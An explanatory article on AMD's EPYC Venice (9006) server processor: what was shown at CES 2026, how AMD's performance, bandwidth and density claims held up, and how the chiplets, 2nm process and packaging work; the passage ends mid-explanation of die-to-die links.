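# AMD's EPYC Venice server processor: what was shown at CES 2026 and how to judge it

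## Server processors and AMD's EPYC line before Venice

EPYC is the line of server processors that the American chip designer AMD has sold since 2017. A server processor is the central processing unit (CPU) of a computer that provides services to other computers over a network. It answers web requests, runs databases and, in artificial intelligence servers, prepares work for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. AMD names the generations after Italian cities: Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and, in 2024, Turin. Venice is the sixth generation. AMD sells it as the EPYC 9006 series, first showed it publicly at the CES trade fair in January 2026 and launched it that July.

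Over those years, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026), AMD grew from a challenger courting hyperscalers (the few firms that run the largest clouds) into a broad supplier to enterprises and telecom operators. It now has to serve AI systems as well.

### One web request through a server

When a shopper opens a product page in an online shop, the request reaches the server's network card, which passes it to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for network cards, storage drives and GPUs. One of the processor's cores, the parts that execute instructions, then runs the shop's software. The largest Turin model has 192 cores, so it can work on many requests at once.

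Each core can also run two streams of instructions, called threads, at once. While one thread waits for data, the other uses circuits that would otherwise be idle. Two threads on one core get more done than one thread, but less than two cores would.

How quickly the core handles the request depends on its clock speed (cycles per second) and the number of instructions it completes per cycle (IPC). *CPU Information*, a list of models from the server maker Supermicro, gives the 192-core EPYC 9965 a base clock of 2.25 GHz and a maximum of 3.7 GHz, or 3.7 billion cycles per second. A processor reaches its maximum only when power and temperature allow.

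The page needs a price and a description, and the core first checks for them in its caches, which are small, fast memories on the same piece of silicon. In Turin, each core has 1 MB of L2 cache to itself and shares 32 MB of L3 cache with its neighbours. If the price is in neither, the processor has to fetch it from main memory, which takes far longer. The memory modules connect to the processor through memory channels, and each channel moves eight bytes per transfer. At 6,400 million transfers a second, one channel carries 51.2 GB/s, and Turin's twelve channels together carry 614.4 GB/s. When all 192 cores fetch data at once, each core's share is 3.2 GB/s, and adding cores without adding bandwidth makes that share smaller.

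The processor sits in a socket, the mount on the motherboard that connects it to memory and PCIe. Many servers have two sockets. The *EPYC 9005 Processor Architecture Overview* (AMD, 2025) explains the drawbacks of adding the second. Three or four links join the two processors, and each link takes up 16 PCIe lanes on each processor. One Turin processor offers 128 lanes, so a pair has 160 of its 256 lanes left with three links, or 128 with four. A core also takes longer to get data from the other processor's memory than from its own processor's memory.

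### Why AMD builds processors from chiplets

A chip factory prints many copies of a design on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. Flaws land on the wafer roughly at random, and one flaw can ruin a die. AMD's *Thinking Small to Think Big* argues for small dies because more of them fit on a wafer and each is less likely to have a flaw. A chiplet is a small die that shares a package with others, so that together they do the work of one large chip.

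The first EPYC had 32 cores on four identical dies of 213 mm² each. The total of 852 mm² was about 10 percent more than a single 32-core die would have needed, according to AMD engineers quoted by The Next Platform, because the four dies needed extra circuits to communicate. AMD still estimated that the four dies together cost 41 percent less than the single die would have, according to 3D InCites.

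A rough calculation makes this plausible. In the simplest model of chip yield, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the density of flaws. Suppose there is one flaw per 10 cm² of wafer. Then 81 percent of 2.13 cm² chiplets are good, compared with 46 percent of single dies of about 7.75 cm². Each working processor takes 10.5 cm² of wafer if made from four chiplets and 16.8 cm² if made as a single die, so chiplets save 37 percent. This saving depends on testing the chiplets before assembly. If AMD packaged four untested ones, all four would be good only 43 percent of the time, and the advantage would be gone. AMD's own figure of 41 percent is an internal estimate against a chip it never built, so it is more certain that chiplets save something than that they save exactly that much.

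In that first generation, every chiplet carried its own memory channels and PCIe lanes. From the second generation on, AMD moved these functions to a separate I/O die in the middle of the package and left only cores and cache on the compute chiplets, which it calls CCDs. AMD's white paper *5th Gen AMD EPYC Processor Architecture* (2025) explains that driving a signal out to a memory module takes more energy than doing arithmetic, and that the analog circuits for it follow a different development path from the cores. AMD therefore makes Turin's I/O die on an older 6nm process and the cores on newer 4nm and 3nm processes (the names are labels for manufacturing generations). It can also redesign either part without waiting for the other.

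The I/O die holds the memory controllers, a small security processor, the PCIe connections and the links to a second processor. Each compute chiplet has its own link to the I/O die, and data moving between chiplets also passes through the I/O die. In some models with fewer chiplets, AMD gives each chiplet two links, which doubles the bandwidth between that chiplet and the I/O die.

Small dies also let AMD make very different products from the same few parts:

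- The EPYC 9965 combines twelve chiplets of 16 cores each, for 192 cores.
- The 64-core 9575F uses eight chiplets that passed tests at a higher power per core, and so can run at higher clock speeds.
- The 9175F has sixteen chiplets with a single active core on each. Every core gets 32 MB of L3 cache to itself, which suits software with a licence fee per core.

Chiplets also have drawbacks. In a white paper on its chiplet designs, AMD (2024) concedes that packaging and connecting the dies can lower the yield of finished processors, and that packing dies together raises power density. Power density becomes a bigger problem with each generation that adds cores.

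### Turin as the baseline

Turin comes with two kinds of core, Zen 5 and Zen 5c. Both have the same logic, but AMD lays out the Zen 5c cores more compactly, fits twice as many on a chiplet and runs them at lower clock speeds.

| | Zen 5 models | Zen 5c models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cores (threads) | 128 (256) | 192 (384) |
| Maximum compute chiplets | 16 | 12 |
| Cores per chiplet | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum L3 cache | 512 MB | 384 MB |
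| L3 cache per core on a full chiplet | 4 MB | 2 MB |
| Process for the compute chiplets | 4nm | 3nm |
| Top clock speed | 5.0 GHz | 3.7 GHz (EPYC 9965) |
| Memory channels | 12 | 12 |
| Maximum memory bandwidth per socket | 614 GB/s | 614 GB/s |

Power ranges from 120 to 500 W across the Turin line, with the 9965 at the top. No single Turin model has all the best figures. The 192-core model has twelve chiplets and reaches at most 3.7 GHz, while the 5 GHz models, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ 9005 Series* describes as suited to managing GPUs, use standard Zen 5 cores. A comparison between Venice and Turin therefore needs to specify the Turin model. The same article gives AMD's figure for the IPC gain from the previous generation to Turin as 17 percent, a useful yardstick for Venice's newer core.

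The 614 GB/s figure for Turin assumes memory running at 6,400 million transfers a second, but AMD's architecture overview lists a maximum of 6,000, which gives 576 GB/s. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 9005 Turin Turns Transcendent Performance with 768 Threads Per Server* probably explains the difference. It reports that 6,000 was the general limit at launch and that AMD planned to qualify 6,400 for certain customers' platforms. Existing Turin servers may well run at the lower speed, so their owners would gain slightly more bandwidth by moving to Venice than AMD's comparison implies.

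### Three jobs for a server CPU

With Venice, AMD began to sort servers by what the CPU does in an AI data centre. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) distinguishes three jobs.

General-purpose servers run databases, storage, websites and business applications. These workloads have different needs, so buyers look for a balance of speed, core count, power use and price.

In a GPU server, which AMD calls an AI host node, the CPU prepares data, schedules work and keeps the GPUs supplied. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) calls an idle accelerator "the most expensive thing in your data center". The host needs fast individual cores and a lot of PCIe bandwidth more than it needs a very high core count.

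Agent servers are the new category. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using other software. The model may request a database search, read the result, write code, have a server run it and then decide what to do next. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong. The model itself usually runs on a GPU, but the searches and sandboxes run on CPUs. In *Advancing Agentic Workflows With AMD EPYC 9006 Series Server CPUs*, AMD (2026) recommends the highest possible number of threads for these servers, because an operator may have thousands of agents active at once.

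A chatbot's answer is mostly one long computation on a GPU, but a single request to an agent can set off several tool calls, database queries, code runs, security checks and network transfers, as AMD (2026) describes in its white paper on Venice's architecture. Agents raised demand for CPUs because most of these steps are ordinary Linux programs, older than agents themselves, that run on CPUs.

AMD has a commercial interest here, but independent measurements support the basic point. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that in agent workloads dominated by tools, tool processing on the CPU took up to 88 percent of the time from request to result. In that extreme case, doubling the speed of tool processing would shorten the wait by 44 percent, while doubling the GPU's speed would shorten it by at most 6 percent. Other agents depend much more on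 the model. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) traced agents built on the Gemma and Qwen models through five benchmarks and found that they mostly read and explored early in a task and shifted to executing and writing later, so the kind of work that reaches the CPU changes during the task.

It is less clear that buyers should choose a processor by its thread count. AMD estimates how many agents a processor can run from its number of threads, without running any agents. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) reports eight experiments, with single agents and with several at once, in which clock speed had the largest effect on how long the CPU's part of a task took and memory latency had little effect. The study leaves chat, web search and data processing for later work, so it does not settle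 the question. It suggests that an operator whose users wait for an agent has more reason to prioritize clock speed, while one who runs thousands of agents in the background has more reason to prioritize thread count.

*AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that cloud providers had added significant EPYC capacity for AI agents in the third quarter of 2026. Most of these servers were Turin machines, by then the most widely deployed EPYC generation in the public cloud. *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) cites analysts who expect that running agents on their own servers, separate from the GPUs, could keep the GPUs busier, but who warn that the extra network traffic may complicate deployment and reduce the savings.

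### When AMD disclosed what about Venice

AMD released the facts about Venice over seventeen months, and much less evidence supports the early claims than the later ones.

- June 2025: At its Advancing AI event AMD announced up to 256 cores, the 2nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth per socket and up to 70 percent more performance than Turin. AMD did not specify the workloads behind the 70 percent, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC Venice boasts 256 cores and bandwidth galore* points out. Su said at the time that the chip had only just come back to AMD's laboratories.
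- November 2025: At its Financial Analyst Day AMD confirmed the Zen 6 core and its dense version, Zen 6c, on 2nm. Mujtaba (2025), in *AMD Confirms Next-Gen Zen 6 “2nm” & Zen 7 “Future Node” CPU Core Architectures*, gives 2026 as the planned launch year.
- January 2026: At CES AMD showed the chip itself in public for the first time, as the host processor of its Helios AI rack.
- July 2026: AMD launched the EPYC 9006 series at that year's Advancing AI event, with model numbers, prices, power ratings and endnotes that set out the assumptions behind its performance estimates.
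- November 2026: At the AMD In Depth event in Las Vegas AMD explained the inner workings of the Zen 6 core, which Chiappetta (2026), in *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled*, covered on 10 November.

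## What AMD showed and claimed in January 2026

Lisa Su held up a Venice processor during the opening keynote of CES in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026. News reports that week combined her few statements about the chip with performance figures that AMD had published two months earlier, and one report included a version of the chip that AMD had not announced.

Anyone who relies on those articles should therefore check who first gave each figure, when, and whether anyone had measured it. AMD's statements about the design of Venice have held up well. AMD's performance figures were projections, and the unannounced version has not appeared.

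### What Lisa Su said on stage

Su introduced Venice about seventeen minutes into the recording, after presenting the Helios rack and its GPU, the Instinct MI455X. According to Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*, she said AMD makes Venice on a 2nm process and that it has up to 256 Zen 6 cores. She also said AMD had "doubled the memory and GPU bandwidth from our prior generation" so that the processor could supply the MI455X with data at full speed. Su promised more performance, better efficiency and a lower total cost of ownership (what a server costs to buy and run), but gave no figures for any of them.

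She did use the 70 percent figure in this part of the keynote, but for the GPU's transistor count. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, 70 percent more than the MI355 before it.

AMD (2026) gave even less detail in its press release of the same day, which named Venice only as the CPU of the Helios rack, without a core count, manufacturing process or performance figure. The release's two endnotes with technical assumptions concern other products: a GPU planned for 2027 and Ryzen processors for PCs.

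The showing brought no new specifications, as ServeTheHome's *AMD's EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display* (2026) pointed out. Su repeated much of what she had said in June 2025, including the sentence, quoted by Tom's Hardware at the time, that Venice "extends our leadership across every dimension that matters in the data center". Her technical claims were also the same, except that in January she left out the 70 percent performance gain over Turin. The omission means little, because AMD gave a slightly higher estimate at the launch in July.

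AMD's rendering of the whole package showed the chip's layout publicly for the first time. ServeTheHome saw what appeared to be two I/O dies in the centre, with eight compute chiplets directly beside them. If eight chiplets carry 256 cores, each has 32, twice as many as the densest Turin chiplet.

Su spoke only of "high performance" Zen 6 cores, without specifying which version. Mujtaba's keynote report for the hardware site Wccftech, *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips*, identified them as Zen 6c, the dense version, and AMD confirmed this at the launch. The distinction matters to buyers because the dense cores run more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* lists launch specifications in which the 256-core EPYC 9996 reaches 4.1 GHz and the fastest 96-core model reaches 5 GHz.

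### Where "more than 70 percent" came from

Mujtaba also wrote that AMD had promised over 70 percent more performance and efficiency, and over 30 percent more thread density. AMD had made these claims in November 2025, at its Financial Analyst Day for investors. Dan McNamara, who heads AMD's compute and enterprise AI business, presented a slide listing ">1.7x performance & efficiency" and ">1.3x thread density" for Venice. Within days, Wccftech's *AMD Zen 6 "EPYC Venice" CPUs Offer Over 70% Performance & Efficiency* (2025) had converted these figures into the percentages that reappeared in January.

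The claim had already become stronger by November. In June, AMD expected Venice to offer "up to 1.7X the performance" of its predecessor, according to insideHPC's *AMD Announces New GPUs, Development Platform, Rack Scale Architecture* (2025). That was a best case, whereas the later ">1.7x" is a minimum. AMD had received its first Venice chips shortly before the June event, so five months of work with them may have made it more confident, but the slides do not give a reason.

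AMD set out the basis for the performance figure in an endnote with the label VEN-001A:

- The benchmark is SPECrate 2017 Integer, in its "base" form.
- Both servers have two processors. The Venice server has the top model of the new generation.
- The Venice score is an internal AMD estimate, while the score for the older generation is a measurement.
- Both date from 30 October 2025, and AMD calls the estimates preliminary and subject to change.

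SPECrate runs many copies of a set of programs at once and measures how much work the server completes. The integer programs perform tasks such as compiling code and compressing data. In the base form, the tester must compile them with a common set of compiler options instead of tuning each program separately. The result is useful to a buyer who wants to fill a server with many independent jobs. It is much less useful for judging how fast one job will finish or how well Venice keeps GPUs supplied with data, which was the role AMD presented for Venice at CES.

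AMD did not print either score in the endnote, but elsewhere in the same slides it cited a published score of 3,100 for a server with two 192-core EPYC 9965 processors. If that was also the baseline for the Venice claim, AMD was projecting a score above 5,270.

Part of that gain comes from having more cores. Going from 192 to 256 cores multiplies the core count by 1.33, so for a total gain of 1.7 times, each core must do about 1.28 times as much work (1.7 / 1.33). Wccftech attributed the rest to IPC, clock speed and other design improvements. The endnote does not break it down further.

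In a footnote on the slide, AMD defined efficiency as the projected SPECrate score divided by the processor's thermal design power (TDP), the power rating that server makers use to plan cooling. The calculation therefore does not use measured electricity consumption, and it leaves out the power used by the rest of the server, including memory, fans and network cards.

With this definition, the gain in efficiency depends on how the two power ratings compare:

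efficiency gain = performance gain × (Turin's TDP / Venice's TDP)

If both processors have the same power rating, 1.7 times the performance means 1.7 times the efficiency. If Turin is rated at 500 W and Venice at 600 W, 1.7 times the performance means only 1.42 times the efficiency, and Venice would need 2.04 times the performance to reach 1.7. AMD's slide gave no power rating for Venice, so an investor could not check the efficiency claim in November. AMD has since launched the 256-core model at 600 W and raised its performance estimate to 1.8 times, according to its July keynote slides (AMD (2026)).

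### What "thread density" means

The density claim can be checked without a benchmark. The largest Venice model has 512 threads and the largest Turin model has 384, a ratio of 1.33, which AMD rounded down to "more than 1.3". ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance* interpreted the slide this way in November. AMD later confirmed it in an endnote to its launch material, which compares the 512 threads of the EPYC 9996 with the 384 of the 9965.

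"Density" here means threads per processor. AMD uses it to estimate how many virtual CPUs a processor can support. Cloud companies rent out computing capacity in virtual CPUs, each of which often corresponds to one thread. A cloud company with a fixed number of sockets can therefore offer a third more virtual CPUs.

Many data centres run out of electrical power before they run out of sockets, and for them the gain is smaller. The EPYC 9996 has 512 threads at 600 W, or 0.85 threads per watt. The 9965 has 384 threads at 500 W, according to AMD, or 0.77 per watt. By that measure the improvement is 11 percent.

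### The report of a 16-chiplet Venice

In his article on the keynote, Mujtaba also wrote that, alongside the 256-core chip, Venice would come in a version with 192 standard Zen 6 cores, spread over 16 chiplets, and 768 MB of L3 cache. He names no source for this and seems to have been the first to publish it. AMD does not appear to have ever made the claim. Su did not mention such a version when she presented Venice, and AMD did not include it in the press release or in the Analyst Day slides on server processors.

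The numbers are consistent with each other if each chiplet has 12 standard cores and 48 MB of L3 cache, since 16 chiplets would then give 192 cores and 768 MB. Other reports about Zen 6, including Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 Venice ES chips break cover*, had already described a chiplet of that size.

The number of chiplets is doubtful. In May 2025, the maximum number of standard cores in the larger SP7 socket was still unknown, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC 9006 Venice CPUs*, which covered an early leak. A month later, Wccftech reported that the standard version would have up to 96 cores in up to eight chiplets. TweakTown also reported a likely maximum of 96 cores in eight chiplets.

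Mujtaba later published both versions in one article, *AMD EPYC Venice "Zen 6C" CPU Die Size Analyzed*. The text repeats the 192 cores in 16 chiplets, but the list of models further down has 96 cores, eight chiplets and 384 MB. The list also gives the standard Venice 192 *threads*, and the entry directly below, for the standard Turin, has 16 chiplets, which may be a clue to the mistake. Someone could have mixed up the two entries or assumed that Venice would keep Turin's layout, but both explanations are guesses.

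The chip Su held was already evidence against the report. It had eight compute chiplets packed closely around two I/O dies, and AMD had not hinted at a second layout with room for sixteen.

AMD lists the EPYC 9966, launched in July, with 192 cores and 768 MB of L3 cache. These totals match the reported ones, but they don't prove Mujtaba right, because they would be the same with either kind of chiplet. A standard chiplet has 48 MB for 12 cores and a dense one has 128 MB for 32 cores, so both have 4 MB per core. Any 192-core Venice built from complete chiplets therefore has 768 MB of cache, whether it uses sixteen standard chiplets or six dense ones.

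The 9966 is much more likely to have six large dies. XPU.pub's *AMD Epyc 9006 package and die* (2026) describes the 256-core model as having eight dies, each with 32 Zen 6c cores and 128 MB of cache. Six of these dies give 192 cores and 768 MB. The clock speed also suggests dense cores. The 9966 reaches 4 GHz, close to the 256-core model's 4.1 GHz. Two 96-core models with 384 MB of cache, the amount eight standard chiplets would have, reach 4.8 and 5 GHz.

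Reports from the launch also put the maximum for standard cores well below 192, but they differ on the exact number. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* gives 96 cores per socket. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD said that standard Zen 6 goes up to 128 cores and that high-frequency models stop at 96.

AMD's product page for the 9966 doesn't list the core type or the number of chiplets, so this is an inference. AMD could also reach 192 cores with eight dense chiplets by switching off a quarter of the cores on each, and Tom's Hardware reported a leaked test sample with 24 cores per chiplet. But eight chiplets would normally have 1,024 MB of cache, and the 9966 has 768 MB.

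Two other models in the launch list help here:

- The 168-core EPYC 9846 also has 768 MB, which fits six chiplets with 28 active cores each. Sixteen chiplets could not share 168 cores equally.
- The 96-core EPYC 9656 has 512 MB, which fits four dense chiplets with 24 active cores each and all of their cache. AMD can evidently switch off cores and leave the cache alone.

AMD sells some models for the smaller SP8 socket with only 2 MB of cache per core, so it may reduce the cache on other models too. Six complete chiplets are still the simplest explanation for the 9966.

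For a buyer, the practical difference is the speed of each core. Someone who read in January about 192 standard cores could have expected them to run at the standard design's clock speeds. The 9966 is better understood as a smaller version of the 256-core chip. Compared with Turin's 192-core model, it has twice the L3 cache and a base clock of 2.9 GHz instead of 2.25 GHz, but its power rating is 100 W higher.

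### How the January claims turned out

At the launch, AMD confirmed the design Su had described. AMD makes the Zen 6 chiplets on TSMC's N2 process, and the largest model has 256 cores. AMD also confirmed the 32-core chiplets and the two I/O dies, according to Tom's Hardware.

How much memory bandwidth has increased depends on the memory the buyer installs. AMD lists the 9966 at 1,638 GB/s per socket with MRDIMMs, a faster type of memory module, and 1,024 GB/s with the usual RDIMMs. Turin's figure is 614 GB/s, so the 9966 has 2.67 times Turin's bandwidth with MRDIMMs, more than the doubling Su claimed, but only 1.67 times with RDIMMs.

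The doubled GPU bandwidth comes from PCIe 6, as Tom's Hardware correctly guessed in June 2025. Each lane carries 64 gigatransfers per second, compared with 32 on Turin, so a GPU that also supports PCIe 6 can exchange data with the processor twice as fast over the same number of lanes.

| Claim | Who made it | When | Measured or projected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm process | Lisa Su, AMD | June 2025, again in January 2026 | Design specification | Held |
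| Up to 256 Zen 6 cores | Lisa Su, AMD | June 2025, again in January 2026 | Design specification | Held, with the dense Zen 6c core |
| Twice the memory bandwidth | Lisa Su, AMD | June 2025, again in January 2026 | Theoretical maximum | 2.67 times with MRDIMMs, 1.67 times with RDIMMs |
| Twice the GPU bandwidth | Lisa Su, AMD | June 2025, again in January 2026 | Theoretical maximum | Held for each PCIe lane |
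| Eight compute chiplets and two I/O dies | ServeTheHome, from AMD's rendering | January 2026 | Seen in the rendering | Held for the 256-core model |
| More than 1.7 times the performance | AMD | November 2025; "up to 1.7" in June 2025 | Projected | AMD's estimate in July 2026 was 1.8 times |
| More than 1.7 times the efficiency | AMD | November 2025 | Projected score divided by TDP | Smaller gain than in performance, because the top model's power rating rose from 500 to 600 W |
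| More than 1.3 times the thread density | AMD | November 2025 | Count of threads | Held: 512 / 384 = 1.33 |
| 192 standard cores in 16 chiplets, with 768 MB of L3 cache | Mujtaba | January 2026 | Neither; no source given | Not launched; the EPYC 9966 has the same totals, probably from six dense chiplets |

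## How the chip is built: 2nm dies, two I/O dies and the package

The 256-core Venice processor has eight compute chiplets with two I/O dies between them. TSMC makes the compute chiplets on its newest process and the I/O dies on one three generations older. AMD also changed how the dies connect, which probably explains why the chiplets are so much larger than Turin's.

### Two kinds of compute chiplet

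Venice uses either dense chiplets (32 Zen 6c cores and 128 MB of L3 cache each) or standard ones (12 Zen 6 cores and 48 MB each). A pre-launch diagram from Wccftech shows eight chiplets per package for either type, which gives a maximum of 256 dense or 96 standard cores.

Launch reports disagree over whether chips with standard cores stop at 96 cores or 128. Eight standard chiplets cannot supply 128 cores, and the 128-core EPYC 9756, which Tom's Hardware lists with 512 MB of L3 cache and a top speed of 4 GHz, looks like four complete dense chiplets. The limit is therefore more likely to be 96, the figure xpu.pub also gives.

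It is less clear how the dense chiplet divides its cache. In *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster*, Mujtaba (2026) saw two groups of 16 cores on each chiplet in a picture of the chip from the July launch event. If each group had its own 64 MB, a core could use only half of the chiplet's cache directly. But the two groups could also share one cache, and the picture alone doesn't show which arrangement AMD used.

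The same Wccftech diagram shows each I/O die with the same kinds of parts as Turin's single I/O die, updated for PCIe 6. The I/O dies' links are part of Infinity Fabric, AMD's network for moving data between dies. The diagram seems to predate the final specification, because it lists a top MRDIMM speed of 10,400 million transfers a second and AMD launched Venice with 12,800. It also lists fourth-generation Infinity Fabric, while AMD's *Engineering the Future of AI* (2025) introduced a fifth generation for the Helios racks.

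The package also holds eight much smaller dies next to the I/O dies, four on each side. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) suggests they could be blank silicon that supports the structure or capacitors that keep the supply voltage steady. Mujtaba describes them as chiplets with management controllers. None of these explanations comes from AMD.

### Die areas and transistor count

Chips and Cheese measured the dies when AMD showed the open package at CES. Such a measurement requires comparing a die's width and height with an object of known size, then multiplying the two dimensions to get the area. Chips and Cheese does not name the object it used or give a margin of error. Mujtaba published different areas without describing a method.

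| | Venice, Chips and Cheese | Venice, Mujtaba | Turin with dense cores, Mujtaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute chiplet | 165 mm² | 155 mm² | 85 mm² |
| One I/O die | 353 mm² | 375 mm² | 426 mm² |
| All compute chiplets | 1,320 mm² (8) | 1,240 mm² (8) | 1,020 mm² (12) |
| All I/O dies | 706 mm² (2) | 750 mm² (2) | 426 mm² (1) |
| Total | 2,026 mm² | 1,990 mm² | 1,446 mm² |

The totals in the table are simple multiplications of the estimates for single dies.

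The two estimates differ by about 6 percent for each die, which is small for this kind of measurement because a 3 percent error in length becomes a 6 percent error in area. A wrong scale would make all of one source's dies too large or too small, but Chips and Cheese has the larger compute chiplet and Mujtaba the larger I/O die, and their totals are within 2 percent of each other. So they may have drawn the border between neighbouring dies in different places. Until AMD publishes exact areas, 160 mm² for the dense chiplet and 365 mm² for the I/O die are reasonable estimates, with a margin of at least 5 percent either way. Neither source measured the standard chiplet.

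Chips and Cheese calculates that a Zen 6 core with its 4 MB of L3 cache takes up about 5 mm², similar to the 5.34 mm² it gives for a 3nm Zen 5 core with the same amount of cache. This comparison probably understates the progress. Turin's 3nm chiplet is the dense version, which has only 2 MB of L3 cache per core, and its area of 85 mm² divided by 16 cores is 5.3 mm². If the 5.34 mm² figure comes from that chiplet, AMD has doubled the cache per core and still made the core and cache together slightly smaller.

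The two I/O dies have a combined area 66 to 76 percent larger than that of Turin's single I/O die, while the compute chiplets grew by 22 to 29 percent. The extra I/O area supports four more memory channels and faster PCIe connections, among other things.

The whole processor has up to 203 billion transistors, according to *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026). That is roughly 100 million per square millimetre over an area of about 2,000 mm².

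### TSMC's N2 process

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. Turin's chiplets use FinFETs, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. Some current still leaks along the base of the fin, where the gate does not reach, and the leakage gets worse as manufacturers shorten the channel.

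N2 is TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors. Each transistor has a stack of thin, horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds every sheet. This gives the gate better control over the current, so the transistor leaks less when it is off and can work at a lower voltage. A lower voltage saves a lot of power because the energy for each switch rises with the square of the voltage.

Nanosheets also give chip designers more choice over how much current a transistor carries. To make a FinFET carry more, they have to add a whole fin, but they can vary the width of a nanosheet. They can use wide sheets in the circuits that limit clock speed and narrow ones elsewhere to save power.

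Mujtaba reports these gains for N2:

- 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or
- 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and
- up to 15 percent more transistors in the same area.

A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each. TSMC's comparison is with its 3nm process N3E, which AMD used for Turin's dense chiplets. Turin's standard chiplets use a 4nm process, so for them the move to N2 is a bigger step than the one in TSMC's comparison.

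The move to N2 could by itself roughly offset the power used by the 256-core model's extra cores. If AMD had kept the Zen 5c core and its clock speed, and had only moved to N2 and added a third more cores, the cores would have used 1.33 times 0.70 to 0.75, or 93 to 100 percent, of the power they used before. AMD also raised the base clock from 2.25 to 2.55 GHz, doubled the L3 cache per core and enlarged the memory system, and the power rating rose from 500 to 600 W.

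The "2nm" in the name identifies a generation of the manufacturing process, not the length of any part of the transistor. Manufacturers once named a process after a real dimension, such as the length of the gate, but they stopped long ago and kept lowering the number with each generation. Venice has 100 million transistors per square millimetre, an average of 10,000 nm² each, or a square with sides of 100 nm. This average includes the older I/O dies and the space between transistors, but even if all 203 billion transistors were on the 2nm chiplets, each would have a square with sides of about 80 nm.

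Process names are also unreliable for comparing manufacturers. The name of Intel's 18A process, which Mujtaba expects in the competing Diamond Rapids processors, stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, but this does not mean that Intel's transistors are smaller than TSMC's.

#### From tape-out to volume production

AMD announced in April 2025 that Venice was the first high-performance computing (HPC) product to tape out on N2, meaning that its finished design had been sent to the factory. By June, AMD had working chips in its laboratories. TSMC began volume production on N2 in the last quarter of 2025, and in July 2026 Mujtaba described Venice as the first HPC product in volume production on N2. HPC here covers server and PC processors, so these claims do not compare Venice with phone chips.

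StorageReview also reported in July that the SP7 version was in production and that systems from server makers would follow in the fourth quarter. The launch came fifteen months after the tape-out announcement, and complete servers were expected to go on sale a few months later.

The exact version of TSMC's 2 nm process remains slightly uncertain. Mujtaba's article on the die areas names N2P, an improved version of N2, in the text but N2 in the list below it. Tom's Hardware gives N2, and AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) refers only to TSMC's 2 nm process. N2P is unlikely because TSMC had scheduled it for the second half of 2026, and the chip was already in volume production in July.

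### What a larger die on a newer process costs

The dense chiplet is almost twice as large as Turin's and is made on a newer process, and both changes make it more expensive. The yield formula from the first EPYC example, e^(−AD), shows by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that Turin's 3nm process has 0.1 flaws per square centimetre and the newer N2 has 0.2.

| | Turin's dense chiplet | Venice's dense chiplet |
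|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.85 cm² | 1.65 cm² |
| Assumed flaws per cm² | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Good dies | 92% | 72% |
| Wafer area per good die | 0.93 cm² | 2.30 cm² |
| Wafer area per core | 5.8 mm² | 7.2 mm² |

AMD would need 24 percent more wafer area per core than before, although a core with its cache takes up slightly less space on the chiplet. Wafers on the newest process also cost more. If an N2 wafer cost 50 percent more than a 3nm wafer, the silicon for each core would cost 86 percent more.

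The larger die and the newer process reduce the share of good dies equally in this example, because the formula depends only on the product of area and flaw density. Halving either one would raise that share from 72 to 85 percent. The die size is fixed, but flaw density usually falls as a manufacturer gains experience with a process, so that part of the extra cost should shrink over time.

The real loss is smaller than the example suggests because AMD can sell many flawed dies. It can switch off a faulty core and use the chiplet in a model such as the 168-core EPYC 9846 or the 96-core EPYC 9656, whose chiplets probably all have inactive cores. AMD also tests each die before assembly and chooses which dies to combine, partly by how well they run at different voltages, according to *Enabling heterogenous integration through chiplet architectures* (2024). This reduces variation between finished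 processors.

### The I/O dies are 6nm

*AMD Reworks EPYC Venice Packaging With Zen 6 for Denser AI Racks* (2026), a post on a personal blog, was among the January reports that gave a 4nm process for the I/O dies. AMD had not announced this at CES, and ServeTheHome's report on the same hardware gave a process only for the compute chiplets.

The slides that AMD (2026) presented in July list "2nm | 6nm Advanced Process" for Venice. The compute chiplets are 2nm, which leaves 6nm for the I/O dies, and Mujtaba's launch report confirms this. These sources supersede any older article that gives 4nm.

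AMD makes Venice's I/O dies on the same process as Turin's because their largely analog circuits gain little from a newer one. This also saves scarce N2 capacity, since the I/O dies make up more than a third of the silicon in the package and only the rest needs N2 wafers.

### How 2.5D packaging connects the dies

In Turin, the dies sit some distance apart on the package substrate, which is essentially a small circuit board. Each compute chiplet has its own link to the I/O die through wires in this board. These wires are coarse compared with those on a chip, so only a few fit under the edge of a die, and each one has to carry a lot of data.

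Suppose a core needs a block of 64 bytes, or 512 bits, from memory, and that the link has 32 wires in that direction. The block then travels as follows:

1. The I/O die receives the 512 bits from the memory module.
2. A circuit called a serializer divides them into 32 streams of 16 bits.
3. Drivers send each stream through its wire, one bit after another, at a very high rate.
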